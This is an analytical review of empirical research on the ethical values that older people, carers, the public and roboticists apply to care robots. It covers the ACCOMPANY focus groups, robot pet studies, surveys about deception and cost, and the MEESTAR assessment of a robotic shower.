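The study is large for focus group research, though it included only ten carers from Britain. Most participants came from panels the project had already set up to try out its robot. Three additional groups in Birmingham watched a video of it instead. Local facilitators led the discussions in the participants' own languages, using the same cases and list of prompts.

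### Four invented cases

In *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, Draper and Sorell (2016) report that participants treated the cases as practical problems and usually looked for a compromise. Participants also gave the robot a job, such as nurse or servant, and applied the rules of that job, or they supposed that the user had accepted certain conditions before the robot arrived.

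Marie is 78 and has leg ulcers that will heal faster if she moves about. Several times a day the robot suggests a walk to the window. She ignores it because walking is uncomfortable and she is afraid of falling. She also sends it to the kitchen for drinks that the nurse would like her to fetch herself. She tells the nurse she is moving more. Her autonomy conflicts with enablement and with her future independence, and her privacy conflicts with the nurse's need to know why the ulcers aren't healing.

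Several suggestions were about timing. A Dutch formal carer wanted Marie to be able to change the schedule, and an older Dutch participant imagined her telling the robot that she would walk in an hour and a half, after her television programme. Other participants appealed to a prior agreement, and one said that Marie had chosen to have "that thing" in her house and so had to accept what it did. But participants did not want the robot to enforce the agreement by withholding drinks, since she might become dehydrated. Most older participants did not mind the robot telling the nurse the truth, because they saw it as part of the healthcare team, though a few found the idea too much like Big Brother.

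Frank is 89 and has one friend left who talks to him about fishing, about once a month. His daughter wants the robot to encourage him to join an online fishing forum, but Frank says he is too old to make new friends. To reconcile his autonomy with social connectedness, participants generally wanted him to try the forum and drop it if he didn't like it. One older British participant called this giving him "a taste". Another pointed out that some people are content alone. This participant knew three people in their nineties, two very outgoing and one who would not go out, and said they had been like that all their lives. Many older participants doubted that online friendships were real. A French informal carer disagreed, arguing that nobody calls a telephone conversation virtual.

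Nina, who is 70, has been bad-tempered since a stroke. She upsets her daughter, and two cleaners have refused to keep working for her. Her robot will not help until she says please and thank you. This rule might save her relationships, but it restricts her autonomy and could leave her without help when she needs it.

Here participants often treated the robot as a servant, or as just a machine that had no right to correct anyone. One older British participant compared the rule to asking a three-year-old for the magic word. A French participant thought that Nina's daughter could simply visit less often. Draper, Sorell and colleagues found in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding* that the older Dutch groups cared more about politeness, even to a machine, and were more willing to let the robot insist on it. However, one Dutch formal carer said that a robot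 should have no power to change an adult woman's behaviour.

Louis is 75 and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, but he recently lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to look after him. They want the robot to alert them as soon as he falls and to block the poker site where he often loses money. Louis objects to both. His autonomy and privacy conflict with his safety, and his choices make work for other people.

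Participants proposed that the robot wait before raising the alarm. A Dutch formal carer suggested that it call for help if Louis stayed in the same place for ten minutes. Louis could choose, within limits, how long it waited and whom it called, but he could not tell it to call nobody. Participants reasoned partly that the robot was in the role of a carer, and no human carer would stand and watch. A British formal carer presented the alarm as part of an agreement, "the bare minimum" that Louis had to accept if he wanted support at home.

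Many participants thought Louis could spend his money as he liked, but they also worried about debt. An older British participant compared the robot to a nurse, who wouldn't come in and suggest a game of poker. On this view, the robot could refuse to open the gambling site, and Louis could find another way to play.

Participants treated the robot as a nurse when Louis wanted to play poker and as a servant when Nina was rude. Draper and Sorell (2014), in *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework*, note that participants picked whichever role supported the conclusion they were arguing for. This makes the roles a poor guide for a designer, who has to decide the robot's role in advance.

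The three types of participant also bargained differently. Older people talked about compromise and, if it failed, usually sided with the person whose home it was. Informal carers relied on persuasion and accepted that they might have to give in. Formal carers talked about negotiation and conceded the least, partly because they had to share their time among several clients.

### Did the six values need revising?

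Draper and Sorell concluded that the six values needed no significant addition or revision. Participants recognised all of them and apparently raised no entirely new ones. They tended to put autonomy first unless someone was at risk of serious harm.

The support was uneven, though. Participants seldom discussed independence as distinct from autonomy, and formal carers said little about social connectedness. Views on enablement depended on the behaviour. Reminders to take medicine were fairly uncontroversial, but participants were much warier of a robot that discouraged smoking, drinking or a poor diet. The discussions did not settle whether enablement is valuable in itself or merely useful for a robot to offer.

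Participants did bring up the cost of the robot and whether it was worth the money. Draper and Sorell took this as a possible sign that cost-effectiveness should be a further value, but pointed out that public money will not pay for every robot. In a footnote at the end of their article on the six values, they had already called cost an extremely important consideration and favoured cheap, simple technology until the price of Care-O-bot fell. That article appeared in March 2014, in the project's final year, so some of the discussions may have come before the footnote.

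They also considered whether users might look after the robot. Other sessions in France had suggested that people might come to treat it as a sort of pet, and simple maintenance tasks could give them something purposeful to do. Neither idea led to a seventh value.

### What participants added

The clearest change was in the weight given to safety. The predominant view in all the groups was that a robot should call for help when someone has fallen and can't get up, even if that person has told it not to. Sorell and Draper had already accepted that a robot might occasionally report a fall against its user's wishes, but only as an exception to the rule that it should not pass on information without permission. Participants wanted an alarm that nobody could switch off completely. They said it should sound before the person came to harm, but were vague about exactly when.

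Participants also accepted tricks that most moral philosophers would object to. One suggested pretending to press the wrong button so that Frank would see the fishing forum as if by chance, and said that sometimes one has to use "fair means and foul". The text of the 2016 article attributes the idea to an informal carer, but the label on the quotation indicates that the speaker was in a French group of older people. Draper and colleagues also quote it in a paper that covers only the older people's groups.

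Participants thought a short deception could help Frank make an informed choice, provided he remained free to reject the forum afterwards. Philosophers, by contrast, usually hold that deceiving people undermines their autonomy because it bypasses their reasoning. Formal carers tended to oppose outright force, but often because they thought it didn't work.

Frank's daughter would be responsible for this deception, unlike the one on the experts' list. Participants doubted that a robot could persuade people, because they considered persuasion a human skill. Some saw an advantage in a robot's ability to keep asking. Draper and Sorell thought such persistence was closer to coercion, because it could wear someone down without changing their mind.

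Formal carers had their own worry, that the robot might watch them at work. A Dutch carer said that it could be programmed "at all times to turn against me". Sharkey and Sharkey's six concerns had not included this one. Draper and Sorell rejected it as an objection because they thought monitoring would not violate a carer's privacy and might discourage neglect. They were more concerned about the older person, whom the robot might record undressed or in private conversation. They also expected carers who already had too little time with each client to resent the robot, unless employers used its records to improve working conditions.

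Carers seem to have underestimated older people's openness to robots. A Dutch informal carer predicted that an elderly father would say "switch that device off", and a British formal carer said that older people are resistant to change. The older participants had misgivings, but they mostly discussed what the robot should and shouldn't do, and did not question its presence. Draper and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier research on older people and technology. One would also expect it from the recruitment, because people who join a robotics project's user panel are probably more open to robots than those who don't, so the carers may have been right about the people they looked after.

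Participants often said that decisions about Louis belonged to his sons, even though his daughters-in-law brought his food, helped with the cleaning and nursed him. Some gave practical reasons. A son might find it easier to lift him or to deal with his nakedness after a fall in the shower, and Louis might listen to a son more readily. Others thought that blood relatives should decide. Jenkins and Draper describe the role of genetic relatedness as a novel finding. This creates a problem for anyone designing the robot's settings, because the relative whose authority is most accepted may not be the one who provides the care.

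### From the findings to a robot

Draper and Sorell thought the six values needed to be put into practice more than revised. Participants had repeatedly imagined an agreement made before the robot arrived. The two ethicists had suggested something similar in the project's first phase and now worked it out in more detail.

Under their proposal, the housing, health or local authority that provides the robot would first explain what it is for and what it can do, ask the older person which functions might be useful, and explain how to refuse or withdraw co-operation. These options might begin only after a trial period, so that the person learns what living with the robot is like. They could also try living without it, to learn what losing it would mean. They could normally veto sharing data with relatives, carers, the authority or particular individuals. If they kept ignoring the robot's prompts,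 the authority would show them the evidence and discuss with them whether to take the robot away.

If the authority takes the robot back when someone recovers, as it would a pair of crutches, a person who enjoys having it around has a reason to recover slowly. Draper and colleagues noticed this problem.

Consent is a harder problem. One older participant in Hertfordshire assumed that nobody had told Marie she must either accept the robot or go into a care home. An informal carer at the same centre wanted users to sign a statement that they were having the robot instead of going into a care home. If Marie signed on those terms, her signature would be poor evidence that she wanted the walks to the window. Draper and Sorell accept that people who cannot agree to the terms will need alternatives, but they do not say what these should be.

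They also suggest that users could press a button to pause the robot's monitoring for short periods when they want privacy, such as during a conversation. But an abusive carer could force someone to press it.

The project's designers had given the tablet a simple face that looked sad when the user refused a suggestion. Draper and Sorell recommended removing the sad expression, because it showed a carer's disappointment rather than the user's own feelings. They also recommended an "ask me later" option, available by default unless there was a medical reason to act at once. Participants had asked for something very similar on Marie's behalf.

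Draper and Sorell also criticised the project's habit of responding to reluctance by offering to do the task together. Company may help someone who is afraid of tripping in the park, but not someone who dislikes walking in the rain. The offer can also be infantilising, even from a robot that doesn't look like a toy, because it treats a considered refusal as shyness.

Draper and colleagues proposed using several simpler robots, each with a fixed role, so that nobody has to decide whether a robot acting as a nurse may also open a poker site. However, simpler robots may do less to make someone feel accompanied. Sorell and Draper had already argued that a combination of simpler machines might be better and cheaper than Care-O-bot, and the focus groups gave them another reason to think so.

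| Feature | Status in October 2014 |
|---|---|
| Tablet accepts a refusal | Already in the design |
| Tablet looks sad after a refusal | Already in the design, and the ethicists wanted it removed |
| "Ask me later" option | Proposed |
| Fall alarm that users can delay but not disable | Proposed |
| Short pauses in monitoring | Proposed, with reservations |
| User agreement with trial periods and vetoes on data sharing | Proposed |
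| Separate robots for separate roles | Proposed |

Little here suggests that the focus groups changed the robot. Draper and Sorell say that the way the tablet accepts refusals is consistent with what participants wanted, but they do not say that participants prompted it. They submitted their recommendations on 8 October 2014, about a week after the project's 36 months ended.

### Why participants' opinions should count

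The project used a method called empirical bioethics, in which researchers revise an ethical argument in light of data on what affected people think and do. The usual objection is that such data cannot settle what is right. Even if every group had agreed that Louis's daughters-in-law should have no say, the daughters-in-law might still have a legitimate grievance.

Sorell and Draper base their answer on autonomy. If a robot is supposed to follow its users' wishes, engineers who have not asked about those wishes may well build something that overrides them. They add that philosophers may also misjudge what older people need. They conclude that users' attitudes should inform the design but need not determine it. The project's panels had shown little interest in a robot that learns alongside its user. Sorell and Draper think the designers could keep this feature if it had benefits that people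 did want, as long as the designers had consulted older people and the robot adapted to each user.

Draper and Sorell treated the focus groups in the same way. One Dutch formal carer liked that patients "cannot cheat" when a robot sends measurements straight to the doctor. They replied that other patients can mislead their doctors, and that nobody should lose this freedom by accepting a robot. They also still treated deception as a departure from genuine persuasion, despite what participants had said about Frank.

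This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but it makes the project a weaker test of the six values. The ethicists counted participants' agreement as support, and kept their own view when participants disagreed about checking up on patients or about subterfuge. Draper and Sorell do not say what result would have led them to rank autonomy lower. They did change their position on safety, but only a little, because their first-phase report had already ranked protection from serious harm nearly as high as autonomy.

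### Could the groups have found a seventh value?

The ethicists wrote the cases to bring the six values into conflict, and Draper and Sorell concede that this "will almost certainly have biased the results". They suggest that participants might have raised other values if the robot had expressed affection or praised its user. The four characters in the cases also lived alone, so none of them had to share a robot.

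The analysis also made a seventh value harder to find. Jenkins and Draper explain that the coders looked partly for passages that matched the six values and partly for new themes. Draper and colleagues used autonomy to cover remarks about people's wishes, about control and about not being treated like a child. Another analyst might have put the last of these under dignity.

Fairness is another candidate for a seventh value. Formal carers pointed out that they had to divide their time fairly among clients, and an older British participant thought there was "a bit of a quid pro quo" between Louis and the women who cooked and cleaned for him. Sorell and Draper had considered giving carers' interests more weight in the framework but were not persuaded. Participants may therefore have already raised a seventh value that was classified under another heading.

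In a later study, *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) began with more open questions. They consulted 23 residents, carers, therapists, relatives and bystanders at a nursing home about a robot that would remind residents about therapy appointments and walk them there. For each stage of the robot's job, the interviewers first asked what mattered to people, and only then showed them cards naming 14 values. The researchers identified 22 values, the 14 on the cards and eight more: care, collaboration, efficiency, enjoyment, individuality, perceived control, humour and mindfulness. Individuality, which means catering to each person's needs and preferences, was the second most frequently mentioned value.

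Relatives also did not want the robot to have information about a resident's family, even for small talk in the corridor. Cases about people living alone were unlikely to raise this privacy concern.

The count of eight extra values depends on how finely the analyst divides them, so it does not prove that ACCOMPANY missed something. Humour came from one participant and mindfulness from another. Zhong and Schmiedel grouped most of the 22 values under five headings, three of which (safety, autonomy and privacy) follow Draper and Sorell. Individuality could probably go under autonomy too.

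Collaboration is harder to match to one of ACCOMPANY's six values, because none of them is about working well together. Staff at the nursing home wanted the robot to tell them when a resident refused therapy or felt unwell, and they expected to help it in return, for instance by getting someone dressed. Leaving collaboration out is understandable in a framework for people who live alone, although Louis had to co-ordinate his daughters-in-law, a doctor and a robot.

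## Robot pets: older people, younger adults and roboticists compared

The carers in ACCOMPANY expected more resistance to a robot than older people showed. Roboticists can misjudge older people too. Robot pets are a convenient way to check for this, because researchers can let different groups handle the same set of robots.

### Eight animals on three tables

In south-west England, Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues (2019), in *Companion robots for older people*, recruited 17 residents of a supported living complex, aged 60 to 99, and 18 roboticists, aged 24 to 37, who were at a research centre's away-day. Each group handled eight animals: Paro, a robotic seal that costs about £5,000; a furry cat and a furry dog from a cheaper range called Joy for All; Pleo, a rubbery dinosaur; Miro, a plastic robot with ears like a rabbit's; a talking Furby; a toy dog that only breathed; and a knitted hedgehog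 that did nothing.

Participants went round in groups of two to four, spending ten minutes at each of three tables. They then discussed their favourites, what a new robot pet should do and what its designers should avoid. The researchers filmed everything and analysed the transcripts.

Older people most often chose the Joy for All cat, while roboticists most often chose Paro. Older people wanted soft, realistic versions of animals they knew, but most of the roboticists thought unfamiliar shapes would suit them better. The two groups disagreed most about speech. Twelve of the 17 older people wanted a robot pet that talked, compared with only two of the 18 roboticists. Older people also liked robots that made eye contact, obeyed commands or seemed to breathe, and the roboticists saw less value in all of these.

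Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues report more of the older people's comments in *Morphology of socially assistive robots for health and social care*. Paro's sophisticated responses did not impress them much, and they joked that the seal was "on strike". Their wish for the robots to speak seems to have come more from loneliness than from ideas about animals. One participant pointed out that people who live alone often don't hear voices, and admitted, "I talk to the furniture!"

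These participants' preferences bear on two of the experts' concerns, infantilisation and deception, although nobody asked them about ethics. They found Miro, Pleo and Furby infantilising and thought them suitable for a child. Ethicists tend to raise infantilisation as a concern about robot pets in general, but these participants associated it with particular shapes, which a designer can change. The robots they found childish were those that look less like real animals, so making a robot more realistic to avoid infantilising people also makes it more likely to deceive someone with dementia.

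The study's comparison is limited because the older people were choosing for themselves, while the roboticists were guessing what someone else would want. The roboticists were also all under 40, so their liking for Paro may have had more to do with their age than their profession.

*User-Centered Design of Companion Robot Pets Involving Care Home Resident-Robot Interactions* (Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues, 2021) reports a follow-up study in five care homes with the same eight animals. The participants were 26 residents, 29 staff and 10 relatives, and all three groups liked the Joy for All cat best. Of the 47 people who said whether they would keep one of the robots in the home, 45 said they would. Some staff and relatives wanted to keep Paro, but no resident did. Staff and relatives were answering partly on the residents' behalf, as the roboticists had been, but their answers were much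 closer to the residents' own. They had watched residents with the robots first, which a design team could easily do too.

The residents also talked about infantilisation more bluntly than researchers do in the literature. One told Paro, "You're making fools out of us, do you know that?" Another, handling Paro and the Joy for All dog, expected to look stupid to anyone watching, so a familiar shape does not entirely remove the problem. Opinions on whether the pets should talk were more mixed than in 2019. Some residents would have loved it, and one thought a talking pet would mean they were both "nuts".

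The preference for familiar animals has persisted. In *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia*, a 2026 care home study, researchers offered residents robotic cats, dogs and birds, and nobody chose a bird. A recreational officer in the study remembered that an earlier seal robot had ended up in a cupboard.

### Ethicists' concerns on one sheet of paper

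The Plymouth team then asked about ethics directly in *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people* (Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues, 2020). They ran a stall at a Science Gallery exhibition on intimacy in November 2018. Visitors handled Paro, Pleo and the Joy for All cat and dog, and 67 of them filled in a questionnaire. The respondents had an average age of 28. Most had older relatives, and 11 had a relative with dementia.

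The front of the sheet asked participants whether they would buy one of the robots for an older relative, how they felt about such robots, and whether they had any concerns. The back listed seven concerns from the literature, which participants rated from 1 (not at all a concern) to 7 (very much a concern). The order matters because participants answered the open question before working through the list.

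Forty of the 67 (60%) wrote that they had no concerns, and 20 (30%) wrote down at least one. The rest were unsure or left the box empty.

| Concern | People who raised it unprompted | Average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access because of cost | None recorded | 4.72 |
| Use of robots for carers' convenience | None recorded | 3.98 |
| Infantilisation | 1 (1%) | 3.45 |
| Deception | 4 (6%) | 3.44 |
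| Reduced human contact | 7 (10%) | 3.06 |
| Injury or harm | 2 (3%) | 2.38 |
| Privacy | 1 (1%) | 2.17 |
| Loss of dignity | 2 (3%) | Not on the list |
| Flat batteries, faults and fragility | 4 (6%) | Not on the list |

The concerns appear in very different orders in the two columns. Reduced human contact was the most common worry when people wrote in their own words, but it came fifth out of seven when they rated the list. Both results can be true, since a few people may care a great deal about something that matters little to the average visitor. Unequal access was rated highest, although nobody had written it down as a concern. Price was a common reason for not buying a robot, and four of the ten people who would have bought Paro added a condition such as "if cheaper". People may not have thought of price as an ethical matter until the questionnaire presented it as one.

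The survey's supplement, *Participant likes and dislikes, and further example evidence*, shows that Paro was the favourite of these younger adults, with 26 votes to the cat's 16. Because of Paro's price, however, more of them would buy the cat (14) than Paro (10). Their preference for Paro makes it a little more likely that the roboticists of 2019 liked it because they were young.

Bradwell and colleagues conclude that ethicists' concerns differ from those of the people likely to buy the robots, and are unlikely to stop those people from buying one. They treat 3.5 as the middle of the scale, which puts two concerns above it. The middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, so only unequal access scores above the middle, which slightly strengthens their case.

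The figure of 30% who listed a concern under the open question is probably an undercount. Several visitors expressed clearly ethical worries when asked for their general feelings. One did not want people to use a robot "as an excuse not to visit their relatives". Another worried that an older person might feel infantilised or "see it as a trick". People also filled in the sheet at the researchers' own stall, minutes after stroking the robots, when it may have been harder to criticise them.

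The researchers also checked whether having an older relative, or one with dementia, affected the answers, since people without such relatives have less at stake. They found no significant difference. But for the question about concerns, the p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05, and one of the three groups had only 11 people, so this is weak evidence that people with and without older relatives think alike.

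No ethicist filled in the questionnaire, so the comparison is between visitors' ratings and the topics ethicists publish on. Ethicists may write about deception because it is a hard problem, even if they don't think it is the most urgent one. If they had filled in the questionnaire just after holding a toy cat, they might well have given privacy a 2.

Unequal access was on the questionnaire because the literature had already raised it, though only with little attention. The finding is a real contribution if the standard is whether participants weigh a known concern differently, and it agrees with what people in ACCOMPANY had said about cost. It also had some practical effect. In a doctoral thesis drawing on this research, Bradwell (2021) recommended a price below £250, a twentieth of Paro's, and reported that users' feedback had informed a new prototype.

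The thesis repeats that ethical concerns are unlikely to be a barrier in practice. That is a prediction about whether people will adopt robot pets, and 39 of the 67 visitors (58%) did say they would buy one. It does not show whether deceiving someone with dementia is acceptable, and the person who buys the cat is usually not the person who might be deceived by it.

In *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) surveyed 825 American adults with an average age of 64. They asked how comfortable people would be, if they had dementia, with their main supporter letting them believe that an artificial companion was a real human. About 69% were uncomfortable, including 44% who were very uncomfortable. Among those aged 65 and over, 49% were very uncomfortable, compared with 36% of younger respondents.

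This robot talked and might pass for a person, which is much worse than a toy cat passing for a real one. Respondents also saw such robots only in pictures. So the two surveys do not contradict each other, and it is impossible to tell how much of the difference in their results comes from the robot and how much from respondents having to imagine being deceived themselves. But the second survey makes it hard to maintain that the public doesn't mind deception.

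### Companionship for some, risks for others

*Exploring intergenerational interactions with tiny social robots* (Hung, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of British Columbia study in which younger people were more worried than older people. Thirteen older adults and 13 students met EMO and AIBI, two desktop robots with expressive faces that can recognise people, give reminders and connect to ChatGPT. The two groups met the robots separately and then discussed them together.

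The older adults talked mostly about companionship. One said that Siri is just a voice, while the robot "has a face and expression". Another described her mother-in-law, who has dementia, dancing with EMO. Several liked the idea of reminders to take medicine or stretch. They complained about practical problems, such as a squeaky voice and a screen too small for someone with low vision.

Students thought the robots were cute but "quite empty for the long term". They worried that a robot might fail after someone had come to depend on it for medication, or that an older person would forget to charge it. They pointed out that someone could trip over AIBI, and that a grandparent who spoke only Mandarin could not use it.

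Hung and colleagues offer three explanations: these robots are unusually endearing, students know more about technology and expect more of it, and older people may be more inclined to focus on the positive. A simpler possibility is that the two groups answered different questions. The researchers asked the older adults what the robots could help with in everyday life, but asked the students to imagine a grandparent using the robot and say what the grandparent would like or dislike. People who imagine a frail relative alone with a robot are likely to think of things that could go wrong. To find out whether age matters, a researcher would have to ask both groups both questions.

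The students' concerns also did not closely match those of ethicists. One student suggested that a robot could imitate her grandfather's voice to remind her grandmother to eat, and thought her grandmother would love it. Few ethicists would accept this without question. Neither group's reported worries included privacy, although the robots recognise faces and can send conversations to an outside company's software.

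*Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (2026) studied a conversational robot in Britain and Japan. According to the summary in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, the 17 participants in London and eight in Osaka saw some promise in the robot's company, but also raised concerns about privacy, control of data, access and the replacement of human contact. These are largely concerns that the Plymouth visitors rated low or left out, raised here by older people considering a machine that listens and answers.

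### Robots that are supposed to know better

Abbo and Belpaeme, of Ghent University, went furthest in concluding that the public had missed something. For *Users’ Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots* (2023), they held focus groups on value-aware robots, which understand human values and act accordingly. A simple example would be a robot vacuum cleaner that goes quiet during an important phone call. The 17 participants were aged 15 to 29 and came from northern Italy.

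They first placed household tasks for robots on a house floor plan. After an explanation of value awareness, they spent ten minutes designing a value-aware robot, then considered how privacy, trust, safety and other factors might affect life with it. Finally, each wrote an imaginary tweet about owning the robot. Twelve of the 17 tweets were positive, and the most common story was about coming home to a clean house and a cooked dinner.

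Abbo and Belpaeme report that people were "largely unaware and as such unconcerned" about a mismatch between a robot's behaviour and human values. They conclude that researchers must identify the moral problems and educate builders and buyers.

This conclusion looks too strong given their own results. Participants feared that a robot might harm someone, and wanted it to process data inside the home. They said it should know which secrets to keep and how to break bad news. For nine of the twelve designs, they specified an owner or administrator who would settle conflicting orders. One participant suggested that if one person tells the robot to clear the table and another tells it not to, it should ask why, since the second person might want another glass of water. Participants also thought it should knock before entering a room, as Sharkey and Sharkey had proposed. Most of these concerns are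 about ways a robot's behaviour could clash with what people value, even if nobody used the phrase.

The facilitator had prompted many of these topics, so they are not evidence of spontaneous concern. The exercise also made it hard to express the larger worry, that a robot might not understand human values. Participants were designing a robot that understood these values by definition, so it is unsurprising that few asked whether it would. When the team asked which rooms should be off limits, participants took the premise seriously and replied that an intelligent robot could work that out or be told. A better test would be to give participants an ordinary robot and ask what they thought it understood.

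### What an absent concern means

*Designing Robots for Elderly from the Perspective of Potential End-Users* also reports that ten older interviewees showed little interest in questions about ethics. Results like this could mean that ethicists have exaggerated their concerns or, as Abbo and Belpaeme conclude, that participants don't know enough to be worried. Bradwell and colleagues allow for both explanations, questioning the relevance of the ethicists' concerns but also suggesting that people may need to hear more about them.

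The fact that nobody raised a concern is not enough to support either reading. A concern may also be missing because it does not apply to the robot being discussed, because the question was about something else, or because the person answering is not the one at risk. Privacy could be missing from the Vancouver discussions because participants knew where their words would go and didn't care, or because it never occurred to them that the words went anywhere, and a list of themes would look the same in both cases.

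An experiment could separate these explanations for a concern such as deception. Researchers would lend a robot cat to families who are considering one for a relative with dementia. After a month, when the novelty has worn off, they would ask the families an open question about their concerns, then give them a list of concerns to rate. They would then randomly divide the families into two groups. One group would spend an hour on deception, hearing from a family whose mother was distressed to learn that her cat was a machine and from another whose mother was calmer with the cat and never asked whether it was real. The other group would spend an hour on cleaning and batteries. Both groups would answer the questions again afterwards, and once more a month later.

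The researchers would also need to check that people had understood. They could ask each person to explain the case against the robot cat in their own words, and then to choose whether to give up a more lifelike model for one that is plainly a machine. If concern rises in the first group and lasts, the earlier silence was probably due to a lack of information. If people can explain the objection well and still choose the lifelike cat, ignorance is a poor explanation for the silence, and ethicists would have reason to think they had overrated deception, at least for families like these.

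Spending an hour on any problem may make it seem more serious. To check for this, a third group could spend its hour on something trivial, such as fading fur, and rate its seriousness before and after. If the ratings for fading fur rise as much as those for deception, the sessions are measuring suggestion. In the Plymouth survey, 6% of people raised deception unprompted. With about 90 people in each group, which is manageable, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 6% and 20%. It would also be worth giving the same questionnaire to some ethicists.

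Even well-informed families can be wrong about what a robot will do, and surveys of opinion can't test whether a feared harm happens, so some concerns also need observation. For reduced human contact, someone could count visits in homes with and without a robot. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) tested concerns about deception and attachment with a real robot. Older adults in two retirement villages met a Pepper robot eight times over four weeks, and for most of them it displayed emotions in some sessions and not in others. The displays made no apparent difference to how people saw the robot or how attached they became, and attachment stayed low to medium. The study analysed only 14 people, relied on questionnaires and used a robot that was there to teach, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a robot cat on someone's lap every evening.

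Deception is hardest to study in the people it affects most. The care home study recorded interviews only with residents who could give informed consent, and van Maris and colleagues excluded two people who scored low on a cognitive test. Researchers can ask people in advance, as Berridge and colleagues did, but someone who hates the idea of a robot pet at 65 may be delighted with a robot cat at 85. A carer cannot tell from a survey which of the two responses to follow.

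## A shower robot assessed by the people who would use it

Most of the robot pets were finished products, so the people handling them could do little more than accept or reject them. In I-SUPPORT, a European research project, researchers consulted people while engineers were still designing the robot. It was meant to wash people who have trouble washing themselves, so the discussions had to deal with nakedness.

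The robot consists of a motorised chair, which moves the user in and out of the shower cabin, and a soft arm that pours water and scrubs. Users can give it commands by speech, gesture or remote control. The official objective on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, covers all of bathing, including washing the buttocks and groin and drying with a towel.

Klein and Schlömer (2017) report in *A robotic shower system* that the researchers first interviewed 30 prospective users and 15 professional carers about what the robot should do. They then held four focus groups with a total of 14 older people and nine carers. The first group was for older people living at home and the second was for carers, and both met at a university centre in Frankfurt. The third brought together residents and staff of a nursing home, and the fourth was for older people in a nursing home. Participants saw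 drawings and a non-working mock-up of the arm, so they had to imagine the shower.

### How MEESTAR works

The groups followed a procedure called MEESTAR (model for the ethical evaluation of socio-technical arrangements). An arrangement means a particular person, the people around them and the technology they use. Manzeschke, Weber and colleagues developed MEESTAR in *Ethische Fragen im Bereich Altersgerechter Assistenzsysteme* (2013) for a German research ministry programme on technology for older people. They drew its seven dimensions from ethical theory and interviews.

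| Dimension | Example of a question for the group |
|---|---|
| Care | When does technical help turn into treating someone as incapable of deciding? |
| Autonomy | How can the system support someone whose ability to decide is in doubt? |
| Safety | What if people feel safer without being safer, or lose abilities by relying on the system? |
| Justice | Who gets the system, and who pays? |
| Privacy | How can designers protect privacy beyond control over data? |
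| Participation | Which kinds of social life does the system help or hinder? |
| Self-conception | How do ideas about old age and technology affect the way people see themselves? |

The group considers each dimension at three levels: the individual, the organisation (such as a care home) and society. It assigns one of four stages to each combination, so a full assessment takes 21 judgements. Stage I means the use is harmless. Stage II means it is ethically sensitive, but people can allow for this in practice. At stage III the use is so sensitive that it needs constant attention or should not go ahead, and at stage IV the group should reject it.

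None of the stages is positive. Manzeschke and colleagues wanted to ensure that a system does little or no harm, so a benefit in one part of the grid cannot cancel a problem in another. They also say that MEESTAR cannot produce a score. It is meant to show where values conflict, and a group should repeat the exercise when the person's circumstances or the technology change.

### A camera in the shower

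The robot in *I-SUPPORT* (Zlatintsi, Dometios and colleagues, 2020) has three cameras that can record colour and depth, two of them inside the shower cabin. The following invented example shows how a group might assess them.

1. **Describe the case.** Ilse is 82 and lives in a nursing home. She can sit and speak but cannot reach her back. The software uses the cameras to find her back and read her gestures, and it stores no images. A carer waits outside.
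2. **Privacy, individual level.** Ilse is naked in front of a lens and has no way of checking that nobody is watching. The group chooses stage III. Someone suggests using only depth images, which record how far away each point is and show a body's shape without an ordinary picture of it. With that change, the group moves to stage II.
3. **Privacy, organisational level.** The cameras also film any carer who comes in to help, and a manager might want to know how long she took. The group stays at stage III until the home decides who may see what.
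4. **Privacy, level of society.** If insurers paid for the robot but no longer for a carer, someone who refused the cameras might have no way to get washed. The group chooses stage IV for that arrangement.
5. **Other dimensions.** A camera could show that Ilse has slumped in the chair, so removing it makes the safety rating worse. Under autonomy, MEESTAR's guidelines say that users should be able to switch a system off. But the arm needs to locate Ilse's back in order to wash it, so switching off the cameras ends the shower.

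The group can now ask the engineers to use depth images, the home to set a rule on access, and the insurer to keep paying for carers. The grid does not show how much privacy Ilse should give up for a quicker response to a fall, so she and the people responsible for her care still have to decide that.

### What participants said

Klein and Schlömer were surprised that the older people liked the idea of the robot, as long as it let them manage their own hygiene. These participants preferred a machine to a carer for such an intimate task because it gave them more privacy. Manzeschke and colleagues had anticipated this in 2013, when they wrote that some people may prefer technical help in situations that cause shame. Privacy was also an established worry about such machines. Robohub's *Balance of privacy and control key to acceptance of robot bath assistants* (2014) reported that public acceptance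 seemed to depend largely on it.

But the published account of the groups describes a robot with pressure sensors that detect contact with the body, and does not mention cameras. The participants may therefore have been comparing a carer who sees them naked with a machine they assumed could not see.

People who do hear about cameras tend to be less enthusiastic. For *Showering Barriers and Interaction Preferences of Older Adults with Mobility Disabilities*, Bhowmick, Shahid and colleagues (2026) interviewed six older wheelchair or scooter users and six carers about a robotic showerhead and asked them directly about cameras and sensors. One older person said a camera would "creep me out" and suggested a heat sensor instead. Others worried about hackers or wondered how they could know who had access.

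In the first three I-SUPPORT groups, participants received three sticky dots each to put on the dimensions they considered most important.

| Dimension | Dots from 11 older people | Dots from 9 carers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 9 | 8 |
| Self-conception | 7 | 0 |
| Privacy | 4 | 4 |
| Care | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 3 | 8 |
| Participation | 2 | 0 |
| Justice | 1 | 6 |

The low figure for safety is misleading, because the older people said in discussion that safety was essential. They may not have wanted to use a dot on something they expected of any shower. For them, self-conception involved the pleasure of controlling the robot and a design that did not mark them out as frail. The carers gave dots to justice because they wanted everyone who needed the robot to get it, whether or not they could afford it.

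Both sides wanted the user to decide when to shower and for how long. A carer said of control in general, "I take the lead and not the machine." Participants also asked for alarms, fall sensors and an emergency stop.

Some older people still preferred a human being. Carers pointed out that they may be the only person someone talks to all day, and that they encourage people to do what they still can, such as washing their own face. Because carers see people undressed, they can also notice skin changes early and prevent pressure sores.

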